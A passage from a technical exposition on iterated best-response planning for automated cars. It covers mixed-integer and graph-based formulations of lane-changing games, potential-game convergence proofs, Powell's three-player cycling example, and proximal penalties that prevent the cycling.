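Fabiani and Grammatico based their game on a mixed-integer problem of this kind. At each step, a car chooses an acceleration, a lane number and the settings of two binary variables, one for each direction indicator. It can switch on at most one indicator. Doing so allows the car to move to the neighbouring lane at the next step but does not force it to. Three rules then link the car's choices to those of nearby cars.

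The same-lane rule sets a minimum gap, which grows linearly with the car's speed.

This rule applies only at the time steps, so a plan can satisfy it even if the cars collide between steps. Suppose the required gap is 30 m and the steps are three seconds long. Car 1 starts 30 m behind car 2 and travels at 30 m/s, while car 2 travels at 10 m/s. Three seconds later, car 1 has covered 90 m and car 2 only 30 m, so car 1 is 30 m ahead. The gap is large enough at both steps, but car 1 has driven through car 2.

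To close the loophole, the cars must stay in the same order whenever they share a lane at two consecutive steps. If d is the distance from car 1 to car 2, this means that d must not change sign. Writing the condition as a product of the two distances would make it nonlinear. Fabiani and Grammatico instead limit the relative speed. With car 2 in front and steps of length τ, the rule is

v₂ − v₁ ≥ −d/τ

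Here the right-hand side is −10 m/s, so car 1 may drive at no more than 20 m/s. At 20 m/s it would draw level with car 2 by the next step, which the same-lane rule forbids, so it must drive more slowly than that.

Khayyat and colleagues also prevent collisions between steps by requiring whichever linear constraint keeps two vehicles apart at one step to hold at the step before. The positions at both steps then lie on the safe side of the same straight line, and so does every point between them.

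The last of the three rules prevents lane swaps. Suppose two cars are side by side in lanes 1 and 2, and each wants the other's lane. Each car's plan shows it leaving its current lane by the next step, so the swap satisfies the gap rule before and after, even though the cars would collide on the way. Taking turns does not help, because the swap looks equally safe to both cars. If two such cars are within a set distance (5 m in the simulations) and signal towards each other, the rule makes the car in the lower-numbered lane stay in its lane. The higher-numbered lanes are for overtaking, so this lets a car that has overtaken move back. The published formula for the distance condition has an "or" where it needs an "and", so code that copied it literally would apply the rule at any distance.

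A solver cannot read a sentence such as "if car 2 is ahead", so Fabiani and Grammatico turn each condition into linear inequalities. Let β be a binary variable that should equal 1 exactly when d ≥ 0, which means that car 2 is level with car 1 or ahead of it. If d always lies between −150 and 150 m, two inequalities are enough:

d ≥ −150(1 − β)

d + 0.01 ≤ 150.01β

When car 2 is 40 m ahead, β must be 1, because β = 0 would violate the lower inequality (40.01 is greater than 0). When car 2 is 40 m behind, β must be 0, because β = 1 would violate the upper inequality (−40 is less than 0). The 0.01 is there because solvers cannot handle a strict "less than".

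The gap rule needs one more trick. With car 2 ahead it requires d ≥ dˢ, where dˢ is the safety distance, and with car 2 behind it requires −d ≥ dˢ. A single formula covers both cases:

dˢ + d − 2βd ≤ 0

But β and d are both variables, and their product is not linear. Fabiani and Grammatico replace the product with a new variable w and add

−150β ≤ w ≤ 150β

−150(1 − β) ≤ w − d ≤ 150(1 − β)

If β = 0, the upper line makes w zero. If β = 1, the lower line makes w equal to d. In both cases w = βd, so the gap rule becomes dˢ + d − 2w ≤ 0, which is linear. The complete model multiplies this by another binary variable, which is 1 when the cars share a lane, and linearizes the product in the same way.

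Fabiani and Grammatico's formulas give 916 variables and 2,844 constraints for the planning problem of a car with eight neighbours and four time steps. Most of them are simple, and commercial solvers eliminate many before the search begins.

In the nine-car test, each of the 27 updates required solving one such problem with the commercial solver Gurobi. The cars drove on three lanes and planned 12 seconds ahead in four three-second steps. Their objective functions penalized being one lane away from the target lane as heavily as a speed error of about 3.2 m/s. The time of 70 milliseconds is an average from this single traffic situation, and Fabiani and Grammatico give no worst-case time. Quirynen and colleagues' slowest solution took almost eight times the average for its scenario, which suggests that the difference can be large.

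The answers are exact only for this model, in which a car is in one lane at one step and in the other at the next. A real car takes several seconds to change lanes and is partly in both for some of that time. Exactness also requires each car to have its neighbours' complete plans. In a variant that Fabiani and Grammatico describe, the cars exchange only their next step and estimate the rest.

### Shortest paths through the free gaps

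Käfer and colleagues represent the same kind of choice as a route through a graph. With the other cars' plans fixed, the planner can compute which stretches of each lane will be free at each time step. Each free stretch becomes a vertex, and each possible move from one stretch to another during a time step becomes an edge. The planner builds a new graph each time a car's turn to plan comes, because the free stretches change when the other cars' plans change.

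Suppose car 1 is planning its motion along a single 200 m lane with two other cars in it. Car 2 starts at 60 m and drives at 20 m/s, and car 3 starts at 95 m and drives at 10 m/s. Car 1 must stay at least 10 m from each, so it initially cannot be between 50 and 70 m or between 85 and 105 m. This leaves three free gaps, from 0 to 50 m, from 70 to 85 m and from 105 to 200 m. In steps of half a second, these gaps change as follows.

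| Step | Car 2 | Car 3 | Gap behind both | Gap between them | Gap ahead of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 m | 95 m | 0–50 | 70–85 | 105–200 |
| 1 | 70 m | 100 m | 0–60 | 80–90 | 110–200 |
| 2 | 80 m | 105 m | 0–70 | 90–95 | 115–200 |
| 3 | 90 m | 110 m | 0–80 | 100 only | 120–200 |
| 4 | 100 m | 115 m | 0–90 | none | 125–200 |

The middle gap closes as car 2 catches up with car 3. At step 4 the two are still 15 m apart, which is safe for them but leaves no room for a third car. The graph therefore has three vertices for each of steps 0 to 3 and two for step 4. If car 1 uses the middle gap, it has to leave the lane before the gap closes.

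A vertex specifies which gap car 1 is in, but its speed and exact position within the gap can vary within limits. An edge links a position and speed in one gap to a position and speed in the next, subject to the equations of motion and the limits on acceleration. For example, if car 1 is at 75 m with a speed of 16 m/s at step 0, it reaches 83 m at step 1, which is inside the middle gap. Edges can also lead to a neighbouring lane, but Käfer and colleagues delete those that would produce a lane swap.

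They have no separate rule against jumping through a car, and with short steps they hardly need one. To get from the middle gap to the front gap in the example, car 1 would have to travel at least 25 m in half a second, which is 50 m/s or 180 km/h. With a minimum gap of 10 m and Käfer and colleagues' 0.3-second steps, a car would have to be 67 m/s faster than the car in front to jump through it. With three-second steps, a difference of 6.7 m/s would be enough.

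Each edge is weighted by the cost of its time step, so the best response is the path with the lowest total cost from car 1's current position to the last step. The graph stays small because each of the other cars adds at most one gap to its lane. With six cars on four lanes, there are at most nine gaps per step, or 270 vertices over 30 steps.

This is still harder than finding the shortest route on a map, where the length of each road is fixed. Here the cost of an edge depends on the position and speed the car chooses at both ends, and these choices also affect the next edge. Käfer and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard in general.

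Each car solves a convex relaxation of its planning problem, which requires no search tree. In the exact problem, a binary variable indicates whether the path uses a given edge. The relaxation allows any value between 0 and 1, as if 70% of the car could drive through one gap and 30% through another.

Branch and bound also begins with a relaxation, but this one is stronger because each share of the car bears the full rate of its own option. At the crossing, if a share p of car 1 goes first and the rest goes second, the relaxed cost is at least

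2.25p + 6.25(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = 1, so the relaxation gives the true best response, 3.5, without branching. The big-M relaxation gave the impossible time 5, with an objective value of zero.

The relaxation is tight when its solution uses only zeros and ones, and Käfer and colleagues prove that the car then has an exact best response. On longer paths, the relaxation may not be tight. Shares of the car that arrive by different routes can meet in the same gap, where the relaxation tracks only their combined position, and the mixture may appear better than any plan a whole car could drive.

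A car cannot follow a mixture of routes, so when the relaxation is loose, the planner must still choose one route, which may cost more than the best response. Käfer and colleagues treat this route as an approximate best response and show that, if its error stays below a fixed bound on every turn, the cars' regrets eventually do too. Such a bound is not guaranteed to exist, because the relaxation can be arbitrarily loose in special cases, such as when the costs are symmetric.

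In the main simulation, two cars in a lane that is about to end merge onto a three-lane highway with four other cars. Each car plans 30 steps of 0.3 seconds, or nine seconds of driving. The loop converged in two iterations, which took 297 seconds on a laptop. Each iteration computes one best response for each of the six cars, so a best response took about 25 seconds on average.

That is several hundred times longer than the 70 milliseconds Fabiani and Grammatico reported, but they planned only four steps and used different hardware and a different solver. The two tests don't show which method would be faster on the same problem, and Käfer and colleagues did not run a mixed-integer solver for comparison. Käfer and colleagues expect to save time by reusing the parts of the graph that have not changed since the last turn.

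They also ran 100 random scenarios with four cars on three lanes. The cars started at 60 to 130 km/h within the same 200 m of road and wanted to drive at 80 to 160 km/h. The sum of all costs fell with each iteration. This is weak evidence that the best responses were exact, because any improvement by one car lowers the sum, even if its response is not exact. The tightness of the relaxation is better evidence. Käfer and colleagues observed that it was very tight in all their simulations, though they have no proof that highway problems always behave this way.

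### Local solvers

Mixed-integer programs and graphs of convex sets need simple physics. Quirynen and colleagues use a linear model that is accurate only when the car turns gently. A second controller, a local solver with a proper steering model, follows the resulting rough plan and plans two seconds ahead. In an experiment with small robot cars, the mixed-integer planner chose a manoeuvre every 0.3 seconds and the local solver corrected the steering and speed 40 times a second.

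A car can also plan its motion with a local solver alone. Such a solver can handle curved roads, realistic tyre models and obstacles of any smooth shape, and it is usually fast, but its answer depends on the initial guess. *A Distributed Model Predictive Control Framework for Road-Following Formation Control* (2016) notes that even a single obstacle in the middle of the road creates two locally best plans, one on each side. Its planner avoids the choice by treating each obstacle as part of the nearer side of the road, which leaves only one way past. This is quick, but the excluded side is sometimes better.

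Another idea is to start the solver from many random guesses and keep the best result. According to *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, this is inefficient because many of the runs end at the same plan. Starting once per manoeuvre is more efficient. *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (2024) describes a planner that first finds a rough path for each way around the obstacles and then refines all of them in parallel. The solver can drift from one side of an obstacle to the other while it optimises, so the planner adds constraints that keep each run on its own side.

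In *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation*, Imran, Peters and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of such a search in 100 random simulated scenarios where three robots had to cross one another's paths. They compared a planner that started its local solver from straight lines to the goals with one that tried up to four promising combinations of routes and kept the result with the lowest objective value. The second planner cut the average completion time from 17.7 to 16.1 seconds (9.4%), though its paths were 2.8% longer. It also kept the robots further apart, with an average minimum distance of 2.53 m instead of 2.06 m. Each run is still a local search in a non-convex problem, so Imran and colleagues do not claim that the result is the global optimum.

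The search takes much longer as robots are added, because Imran and colleagues plan for all the robots jointly and have to consider combinations of routes. One planning step took 44 milliseconds with three robots, 74 with four, 232 with five and 1,269 with six. One scenario with five robots had 270 combinations, which corresponds to about three routes per robot. In iterated best response only one robot replans at a time, so a turn would need about three runs of the solver. However, robots that change routes one at a time may never find a combination that requires two of them to change together.

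### Choosing from a list of candidate plans

The simplest method is to list candidate plans, remove those that would cause a collision, and choose the remaining plan with the lowest value of the cost function. Distelzweig and colleagues use a softer version, in which each car gradually shifts weight towards the plans that score well against the other cars' plans. Because the list can mix different manoeuvres, the planner can't get stuck on one side of an obstacle. The cost function and the physics can be as complicated as the designer likes, since the planner only has to evaluate them.

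The result is a best response only within the list. Suppose car 1's list contains the whole seconds from 3 to 9, and car 2 crosses at 5.5. The times 3, 8 and 9 are feasible, and 3 has the lowest cost, 4. The true best response, 3.5, has a cost of 2.25, and a list with half-seconds would include it. Refining the list takes little computation when car 1 chooses only a crossing time, but a full plan has many more dimensions. Even without lane changes, three possible accelerations at each of ten steps give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, plans. Planners therefore use short lists of typical manoeuvres, which may omit unusual ones.

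When the loop stops, no car can improve by switching to another plan on its list, but a plan that is not on the list might still be better. Branch and bound gives an upper bound on how much better it could be, but neither a list nor a local solver does. A designer can at least keep the loop safe by always including the car's current plan among the candidates.

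## Why the procedure settles when the cars' costs share a potential function

Even if every car computes an exact best response, the turns could go on forever, because each new plan may give the other cars a reason to move again. The standard proof that the loop stops uses a potential function, a number calculated from all the plans that falls whenever a car improves its own plan.

### One function for all the cars

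Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the idea for ordinary games in 1996, and Facchinei and colleagues extended it to games with shared constraints. Let x be a feasible profile, and let (yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) be another feasible profile in which only car i has a different plan. A function P is an exact potential if, for every car and every such pair of profiles,

P(x) − P(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) = Jᵢ(x) − Jᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ)

If car 1 changes its plan and lowers its cost by 1, the potential P also falls by 1. If car 2 then lowers its own cost by 4, P falls by another 4. The cars don't need to compute P or try to reduce it.

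Sagratella, in *Algorithms for generalized potential games with mixed-integer variables*, also uses a weaker kind of potential, called ordinal, which falls exactly when the car's own cost falls, but not necessarily by the same amount. An ordinal potential is enough to show that the cars never return to an earlier profile after an improvement. An exact potential also lets us count how many improvements there can be.

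### Two kinds of cost that have a potential

The simplest case is the one in which each car's cost depends only on its own plan, as in the highway games of Fabiani and Grammatico and of Käfer and colleagues. The sum of all the costs is then an exact potential. When car i changes its plan, only Jᵢ changes, so the sum changes by the same amount. At the crossing, this gives

P(t₁, t₂) = (t₁ − 5)² + (t₂ − 5.5)²

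Many planners also charge a car for being close to others, even when the gap is legal. Car i's cost then has a part Sᵢ that depends only on its own plan and a term cᵢⱼ for each other car j:

Jᵢ = Sᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ cᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i

Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Potential Game-Based Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, prove that this game has an exact potential if the proximity terms are symmetric, meaning that cᵢⱼ = cⱼᵢ for every pair. *Potential iLQR* (2021) states the same condition: any two agents must penalize collisions with each other in the same way. The potential is

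P = Σ Sᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ cᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), with the second sum over pairs i < j

When car i moves, Sᵢ changes, and so does the term for each pair that includes car i. These are exactly the terms in car i's cost. All other terms stay the same.

The potential must count each pair's proximity cost only once, as Mai, Liwang and colleagues (2025) emphasize in *Game-Theoretic Safe Multi-Agent Motion Planning with Reachability Analysis*. The plain sum of the cars' costs counts it twice, once for each car, so the sum can rise when a car improves its plan. Suppose proximity at the crossing adds 12 divided by the gap in seconds to each car's cost. If car 1 crosses at 5 seconds and car 2 at 7.5, each has a proximity cost of 4.8. Car 2's best response is to cross at 7 seconds. Its timing penalty falls from 4 to 2.25 and its proximity cost rises from 4.8 to 6, so its total cost falls by 0.55. But car 1's cost rises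 by 1.2, so the sum of the two costs rises by 0.65. The potential, which counts the proximity cost once, falls from 8.8 to 8.25, the same reduction as in car 2's cost.

*Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations* (Liu and Liu, 2026) uses costs of this form for five cars at a crossing. Each car's cost includes a penalty for deviating from its reference speed and, for every other car, a term approximately equal to one divided by the squared distance between them. The terms between cars are symmetric because distance is the same in both directions.

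### Every turn lowers the potential

Suppose the current profile is feasible and it is car i's turn.

1. Car i's current plan is feasible, so its best response costs no more than that plan. Call the saving s, which may be zero.
2. No other car moves, so by the definition of an exact potential, P falls by exactly s.
3. The new profile is feasible, so the next car can start from step 1.

P therefore never rises, and it falls every time a car changes its plan to lower its own cost. The table shows the values of P at the crossing for the three ways of updating, starting from (4, 8).

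| Step | Car 1 first | P | Car 2 first | P | Both at once | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (4, 8) | 7.25 | (4, 8) | 7.25 | (4, 8) | 7.25 |
| 1 | (5, 8) | 6.25 | (4, 6) | 1.25 | (5, 6) | 0.25 |
| 2 | (5, 7) | 2.25 | (4, 6) | 1.25 | (4, 7) | 3.25 |
| 3 | (5, 7) | 2.25 | | | (5, 6) | 0.25 |

If car 1 moves first, P falls by 1 and then by 4, which are the savings of car 1 and car 2. If both cars move at once, step 2 of the argument fails, and P jumps from 0.25 to 3.25 and back. P is 0.25 at (5, 6), which is lower than at any feasible profile, but the cars there are only one second apart.

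### Why all the cars need the same constraint

The argument also fails if each car enforces only its own minimum safe gap. Suppose car 1 requires two seconds and car 2 requires three. They start at (2.5, 5.5), which satisfies both requirements, and car 1 moves first.

| Turn | t₁ | t₂ | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.5 | 5.5 | 6.25 |
| Car 1 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 2.25 |
| Car 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3.25 |
| Car 1 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.25 |
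| Car 2 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 4.25 |
| Car 1 | 5 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Car 2 | 5 | 8 | 6.25 |

Every time car 1 moves closer, car 2's current plan violates car 2's own rule. Car 2 has to retreat, which raises its cost and therefore P. The cars settle at (5, 8), but P ends at its starting value, so P can't be the reason they settle.

For this reason, the definition of Facchinei and colleagues requires one set X for all players and a function P. Here X would use the larger gap, three seconds, for both cars. Car 1 then could not move to 3.5, and (2.5, 5.5) would already be an equilibrium. Limits that concern only one car, such as its maximum acceleration, can differ between cars because no other car's move can violate them. *Efficient Constrained Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization using Dynamic Potential Games* (2022) points out that when the coupling constraints are shared, the remaining conditions for a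 potential concern only the costs.

In Fabiani and Grammatico's highway game, the safety distance a car needs grows with its own speed. The cars still share a common feasible set, because the constraints of all the cars are stacked into one system and each best response must satisfy the whole system. Suppose a car at 30 m/s needs 30 m and a car at 20 m/s needs 20 m. The slower car may not move into the faster car's lane 25 m ahead of it, although the slower car's own constraint would allow it. If each car had to satisfy only its own constraints, the proofs that P falls and that the plans stay safe would no longer hold.

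### Why the changes run out

If every car chooses from a finite list of plans, there are finitely many profiles. Every improvement lowers P, so no profile can recur. The loop must therefore stop at an exact equilibrium among the listed plans.

With continuous speeds and positions, there are infinitely many profiles. The savings could shrink from 1 to ½ to ¼ and so on, and the cars would keep changing their plans forever while P fell by less than 2 in total. The threshold ε rules this out: cars ignore smaller savings, so each change lowers P by at least ε. If P starts at P_start and cannot fall below P_min on the feasible set, then

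number of changes ≤ (P_start − P_min) / ε

The loop must therefore stop, and its stopping test ensures that the result is an ε-equilibrium. Fabiani and Grammatico use this argument to prove that the procedure stops after finitely many iterations, as do Mai and colleagues.

At the crossing, P_start is 7.25 and P_min is 1.125, the value at (4.25, 6.25). With ε = 0.5, the bound is 6.125 / 0.5 = 12.25, so there can be at most 12 changes. The procedure actually makes two changes if car 1 goes first and one if car 2 does. P_min is rarely available to a planner, but any lower bound on P can replace it. Squared costs cannot be negative, so using zero gives at most 14 changes.

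Turns that produce no change also take computing time. With N cars in a fixed order, there can be at most N turns per change, plus a last sweep with no changes. For the two cars, the limit is 2 × 12 + 2 = 26 turns. Sagratella gives a similar bound that replaces the potential difference with an estimate based on the steepness of P and the size of the feasible set. This bound doesn't depend on knowing the starting profile, but it is much looser. If both crossing times lie between 0 and 10 seconds, it allows more than 1,600 turns.

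If the best responses are inexact, the bound on the number of changes still holds, because any change that saves at least ε still lowers P enough. However, the loop can stop before it reaches an ε-equilibrium if a local solver fails to find a better passing order, as happened at (7.5, 5.5).

### Whole-number choices such as lanes

When lanes are whole numbers, a car can't move gradually from lane 1 to lane 2, so many optimisation proofs don't apply because they rely on small steps, slopes or averages of two plans. The proof above still works because it only subtracts one cost from another. In Fabiani and Grammatico's simulations, for instance, being one lane away from the target adds 10 to a car's cost at each of four steps. If a car already has its desired speed and can move over immediately, doing so lowers its cost by 40, and P also falls by 40. The proof also requires P to have a lower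 bound and each car to have a best response, and using whole-number lanes doesn't prevent either.

When some variables must be whole numbers, however, making ε smaller may not lead to an exact equilibrium. Sagratella gives an example in which two players share two units of room. Player 1 wants as little as possible, and player 2 wants as many whole units as possible. If player 1 takes 0.01, only one whole unit is left for player 2. Player 1 could improve its outcome by only 0.01 by giving up its share, so this is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.01. The same reasoning applies to 0.001 and every smaller positive amount. But these ε-equilibria approach a point that is not an equilibrium, because when player 1 takes exactly zero, a second whole unit becomes available and player 2 wants it.

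This can't happen when every choice is a whole number and the feasible set is finite, because there is then a smallest possible saving. Any ε below that saving gives an exact equilibrium.

Even when ε is very small, it limits only how much a car could still lower its cost, so the car's plan may be far from its best response. At (7.05, 5.05), car 1 crosses second. It could lower its cost by 0.4 by crossing first, at 3.05, but with ε = 0.5 the loop leaves its plan unchanged, four seconds from its best response.

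### What the proof leaves open

Without a threshold, P still converges, because it never increases and has a lower bound. The plans may not converge, though, as a counterexample by Michael Powell shows.

The loop does not necessarily minimise P. Any profile that minimises P over the whole feasible set is an equilibrium, so at least one equilibrium exists whenever P has a minimum there, but there may be others. Sagratella describes two players who choose numbers x₁ and x₂, each preferring a larger number, up to 4. Player 2 must choose a whole number, and x₁ must lie between x₂ − ½ and x₂. At (0, 0), player 1 can't increase x₁ without exceeding x₂, and player 2 can't increase x₂ by a whole unit without leaving x₁ more than ½ below it. So (0, 0) is an equilibrium, although (4, 4) would be better for both players. The profiles (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) are equilibria for the same reason.

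Mai and colleagues, who use penalties to keep agents apart, say that the procedure ends at a local minimum of the potential, and that which minimum it reaches depends on the order of the turns. With a hard shared constraint, the end point may not be a local minimum. At (5, 7), P is 2.25. If both cars cross a tenth of a second earlier, at (4.9, 6.9), the gap is still two seconds and P falls to 1.97. The loop can't find this improvement because both cars would have to change their crossing times together. The descent argument does not establish how much worse such outcomes are for the cars as a group.

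The proof's bound is also too loose to predict how long the loop takes in practice. Fabiani and Grammatico set ε to 10⁻¹² in their simulations, so the bound would allow a trillion changes if P started 1 above its minimum. Their nine cars needed 27 updates, or three per car on average, though this result covers only one traffic situation.

### How well real costs fit

Costs that depend only on a car's own plan are a reasonable model of comfort, travel time and lane preference. It is more doubtful that proximity costs are symmetric. Liu and colleagues say that most published cost functions for automated driving have the symmetric form or need only slight changes to fit it. But symmetric penalties are convenient for engineers to write down, so their use in published models doesn't show that two drivers mind a small gap equally.

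Liu, Tseng and colleagues (2023), in *Game Projection and Robustness for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, give two situations in which drivers probably don't worry about each other equally. One is right of way, where the driver on the minor road has to worry more about the driver on the major road than the reverse. The other is a sedan merging next to a large truck.

Some of this asymmetry is harmless. Suppose car 1 pays 2c for proximity and car 2 pays c. Halving car 1's entire cost changes none of its best responses, because the ranking of its plans stays the same. Both cars then pay c, and

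P = ½S₁ + S₂ + c

is an exact potential for the rescaled game. The only difference for the counting argument is that a saving of ε by car 1 now lowers P by ½ε.

*Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for such rescaling to succeed. Let λᵢⱼ be the weight that car i gives to its proximity to car j. There must be positive factors pᵢ such that pᵢλᵢⱼ = pⱼλⱼᵢ for every pair. Two cars with positive weights can always meet this condition, but three may not. If car 1 weights car 2 twice as heavily as car 2 weights car 1, and the same holds for car 2 with car 3 and for car 3 with car 1, then p₂ must be twice p₁, p₃ twice p₂, and p₁ twice p₃, which is impossible for positive numbers.

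Differences in size are easier to handle, because suitable rescaling factors always exist if each weight is the product of how sensitive one vehicle is and how imposing the other is. Hu and colleagues simulated nine vehicles of three sizes with weights of this kind, plus small random errors so that no exact rescaling was possible. They minimised the potential directly instead of letting the vehicles take turns, then checked how much each vehicle could cut its cost by deviating. One large vehicle could have cut its cost by 64.7% without rescaling, but no vehicle could have cut its cost by more than 3.8% with it. Rescaling slightly increased the possible gain for two of the small vehicles, from about 0.01% to up to 2.3%.

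Rescaling fails when one driver cares about a gap and the other ignores it, as would happen under an absolute right of way, because zero times any positive factor is still zero. The loop may still settle, since a potential is sufficient for settling but not necessary. If two cars affect each other only through these costs, the one that ignores the other chooses its plan once and never changes it, so the other has to respond only once.

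A designer can also represent right of way without asymmetric proximity costs. In another simulation, Hu and colleagues used the same proximity costs for all the cars but weighted deviation from target speed at 300 for cars on the major road and 10 for cars on the minor road. The major-road cars kept close to their target speeds, while the following cars on the minor road slowed down and waited.

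When some asymmetry remains, a function may still match each car's savings to within an error α. Hu and colleagues construct one by averaging the two weights of each pair. The bound on α grows with the planning horizon, the largest possible proximity penalty and the difference between the weights. The proof that the procedure stops still holds if ε is larger than α, because each change then lowers the function by at least ε − α. At the crossing, an error of 0.1 with ε = 0.5 would raise the maximum number of changes from 12 to 15, if the function's starting value and minimum stayed the same.

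Liu and colleagues take a more general approach, which applies to any game where each car has a finite list of plans. They replace the game with the potential game closest to it. An equilibrium of the substitute is also an equilibrium of the original if no cost has changed by more than half of the smallest loss that any car would suffer by deviating. For example, if every alternative plan costs its car at least 1 more, the equilibrium still holds when the costs are off by up to 0.5.

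The test had three cars choosing between two lanes, which gives only eight profiles. Six cars with ten candidate plans each would give a million, and the method compares costs at all of them. The safety margin also shrinks as the lists of candidate plans become finer, because each car then has alternatives that cost almost the same as its best plan. An equilibrium of the substitute game is therefore a more reliable guide to whether a driver will yield than to whether the driver will brake at 2 or 3 m/s².

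## How the procedure can cycle, and the changes that prevent it

If the game has an exact potential and a car changes its plan only for a saving above a threshold ε, the loop must stop. Many versions of iterated best response have no threshold and let a car change its plan for any saving, however small. The potential still never rises, but the plans of three or more cars can then cycle forever. If the game has no potential, even two cars' plans can cycle forever, and a threshold may not prevent it.

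### Three players who never settle

Facchinei and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a slight variant of an example that Michael Powell published in 1973. Three players each choose a number between −10 and 10, and all three have the same cost:

P = −x₁x₂ − x₂x₃ − x₁x₃ + Σ max(0, |xᵢ| − 1)²

Because all players share the same cost, P is also an exact potential. The products lower the cost when players choose numbers with the same sign, and the last term raises it when a number is above 1 or below −1. Let s be the sum of the other two players' numbers. A player's best response is 1 + s/2 if s is positive and −1 + s/2 if s is negative, as long as this stays within the limits. If s is zero, every number from −1 to 1 is a best response.

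Suppose the players start at (−1.01, 1.005, −1.0025) and take turns in order. For player 1, s is 0.0025, which is barely positive, so player 1 jumps from −1.01 to 1.00125. For player 2, s is now −0.00125, so player 2 jumps from 1.005 to −1.000625. Player 3 then jumps from −1.0025 to about 1.0003. All three numbers have changed sign, and each one's distance from 1 or −1 is an eighth of what it was. The next sweep changes the signs back, and the signs keep alternating forever. The profiles approach a cycle of six points, in the following order.

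| Player who just moved | Profile | Player who moves next | Player who could save 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, −1) | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | (1, −1, −1) | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | (1, −1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | (−1, −1, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | (−1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | (−1, 1, −1) | 1 | 2 |

P is 1 at all six points, and none of them is an equilibrium. At (1, 1, −1), for example, player 3 could lower P from 1 to −4 by switching from −1 to 2. But player 2 moves first and switches to −1, which makes s zero for player 3 and leaves player 3 nothing to gain. Player 1 could now save 5, but player 3 moves next and removes that gain. At each of the six points, some player could save 5, but it is another player's turn.

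The potential falls on every turn, from 1.0102 at the start to 1.0013 after one sweep and 1.0002 after two. It approaches 1, although its minimum is −57, at (10, 10, 10) and (−10, −10, −10). Each player's problem is very easy, with one variable, a convex cost, a fixed interval to choose from and no shared constraint.

With only two players, the procedure cannot cycle in this way. The player who moved last has no regret because it has just chosen a best response, so only the other player, who moves next, can have any. Since the savings together cannot exceed the total fall in P, they must shrink to zero, and both players' regrets shrink with them. Facchinei and colleagues prove that for two players every limit point of the plain procedure, meaning every profile that the plans approach again and again, is an equilibrium. The players' problems need not be convex, but each player must solve its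 problem exactly. The proof also needs a continuity condition, which matters again below.

### A penalty on changing plan

For three or more players, Facchinei and colleagues add a charge for moving away from the current plan. On its turn, player i minimises

Jᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) + τ‖xᵢ − xᵢ,old‖²

where τ is a positive number and ‖xᵢ − xᵢ,old‖ is the distance between the new plan and the old one. In the cycle above, player 1's first jump covers a distance of 2.01 and saves only 0.005. With τ = 0.5 the jump would incur a charge of 2.02, so player 1 would not make it.

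Facchinei and colleagues tested the penalty with τ = 0.5 from the starting point (−1.1, 1.05, −1.025). Player 1 moves only to −1.025, player 2 crosses over to −1, and player 3 moves to −1.68. All three values are now negative, which gives each player a reason to go lower. They report that the players reached the equilibrium (−10, −10, −10) in eight iterations. That count fits a penalty half as large, (τ/2)‖xᵢ − xᵢ,old‖². With the formula as printed, the players need eleven iterations.

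The penalty works because a player now changes its plan only if the saving is at least as large as the charge. In a game with an exact potential, this limits the total movement:

sum of all squared distances ≤ (P_start − P_min) / τ

The steps must therefore shrink to zero, whereas every jump in Powell's cycle has length at least 2. Once the steps are tiny, the profile barely changes during a sweep, so if each player has almost nothing to gain on its own turn, no player has much to gain at that profile.

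A curved cost function can have the same effect as the penalty. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) uses a standard inequality for this. If a player's cost is strongly convex with modulus ρ, meaning it curves upwards at least as much as ρx²/2, then moving a distance d to the best response lowers the cost by at least ρd²/2. In the crossing game with a fixed passing order, the modulus is 2, so a car whose best response changes its time by d seconds lowers its cost by at least d². Powell's cost is a straight line between −1 and 1, so a player can jump from one end to the other while barely lowering its cost.

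Facchinei and colleagues prove that if each player's own problem is convex, every limit point is an equilibrium for any fixed τ above zero, even if players use different values. The penalty on squared distance cannot keep a player at its current plan when a better one exists. With convexity, a small step towards the better plan is also an improvement, and for a small enough step the penalty is negligible compared with that improvement.

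This reasoning fails when a car has to choose a passing order. At (7.5, 5.5), car 1 could lower its objective by 4 by crossing first, at 3.5, but it cannot get there in small steps. With τ = 0.5, the penalty for moving four seconds is 8, which exceeds the gain, so car 1 does not move. For every fixed τ, Facchinei and colleagues construct a two-player game in which the penalty keeps the players at a profile that is not an equilibrium.

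For non-convex problems, the procedure therefore drives τ to zero. After each sweep, it compares τ with the largest distance any player moved. If that distance is smaller, τ drops to it, but never to less than a tenth of its previous value. At (7.5, 5.5) neither car moves, so τ falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The penalty for crossing first is now 0.8, and car 1 switches to 3.5. The theorem for this version covers the limit points of the sweeps after which τ is reduced. It again requires each player to find the best plan across all manoeuvres.

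Facchinei and colleagues suggest ending the loop when the profile hardly changes during a sweep. At (7.5, 5.5) with τ = 0.5, this test would end the loop at once, before τ had fallen and while car 1 could still lower its objective by 4. A planner can avoid stopping too early by first computing each car's best response without the penalty.

Minimising P for all players at once with a local solver does not avoid these difficulties. Facchinei and colleagues change Powell's example so that x₃ must be at least 1 or at most −1, which splits the feasible set into two pieces, much as the passing order does. The usual conditions for an optimum hold at (1, 1, −1), where P = 1, so a joint solver may stop there, even though player 3 alone could lower P to −3 by changing x₃ to 1. A single player with one variable can easily check both pieces, but searching over all the players' variables together is much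 harder.

### A gap that opens only in the limit

All three theorems assume inner semicontinuity. This means that if a car has a feasible plan and the other cars change their plans by a small enough amount, the car still has a feasible plan close to its original one, unless it has no feasible plan at all. Traffic can violate this assumption when the gap between two cars is exactly as large as a third car needs.

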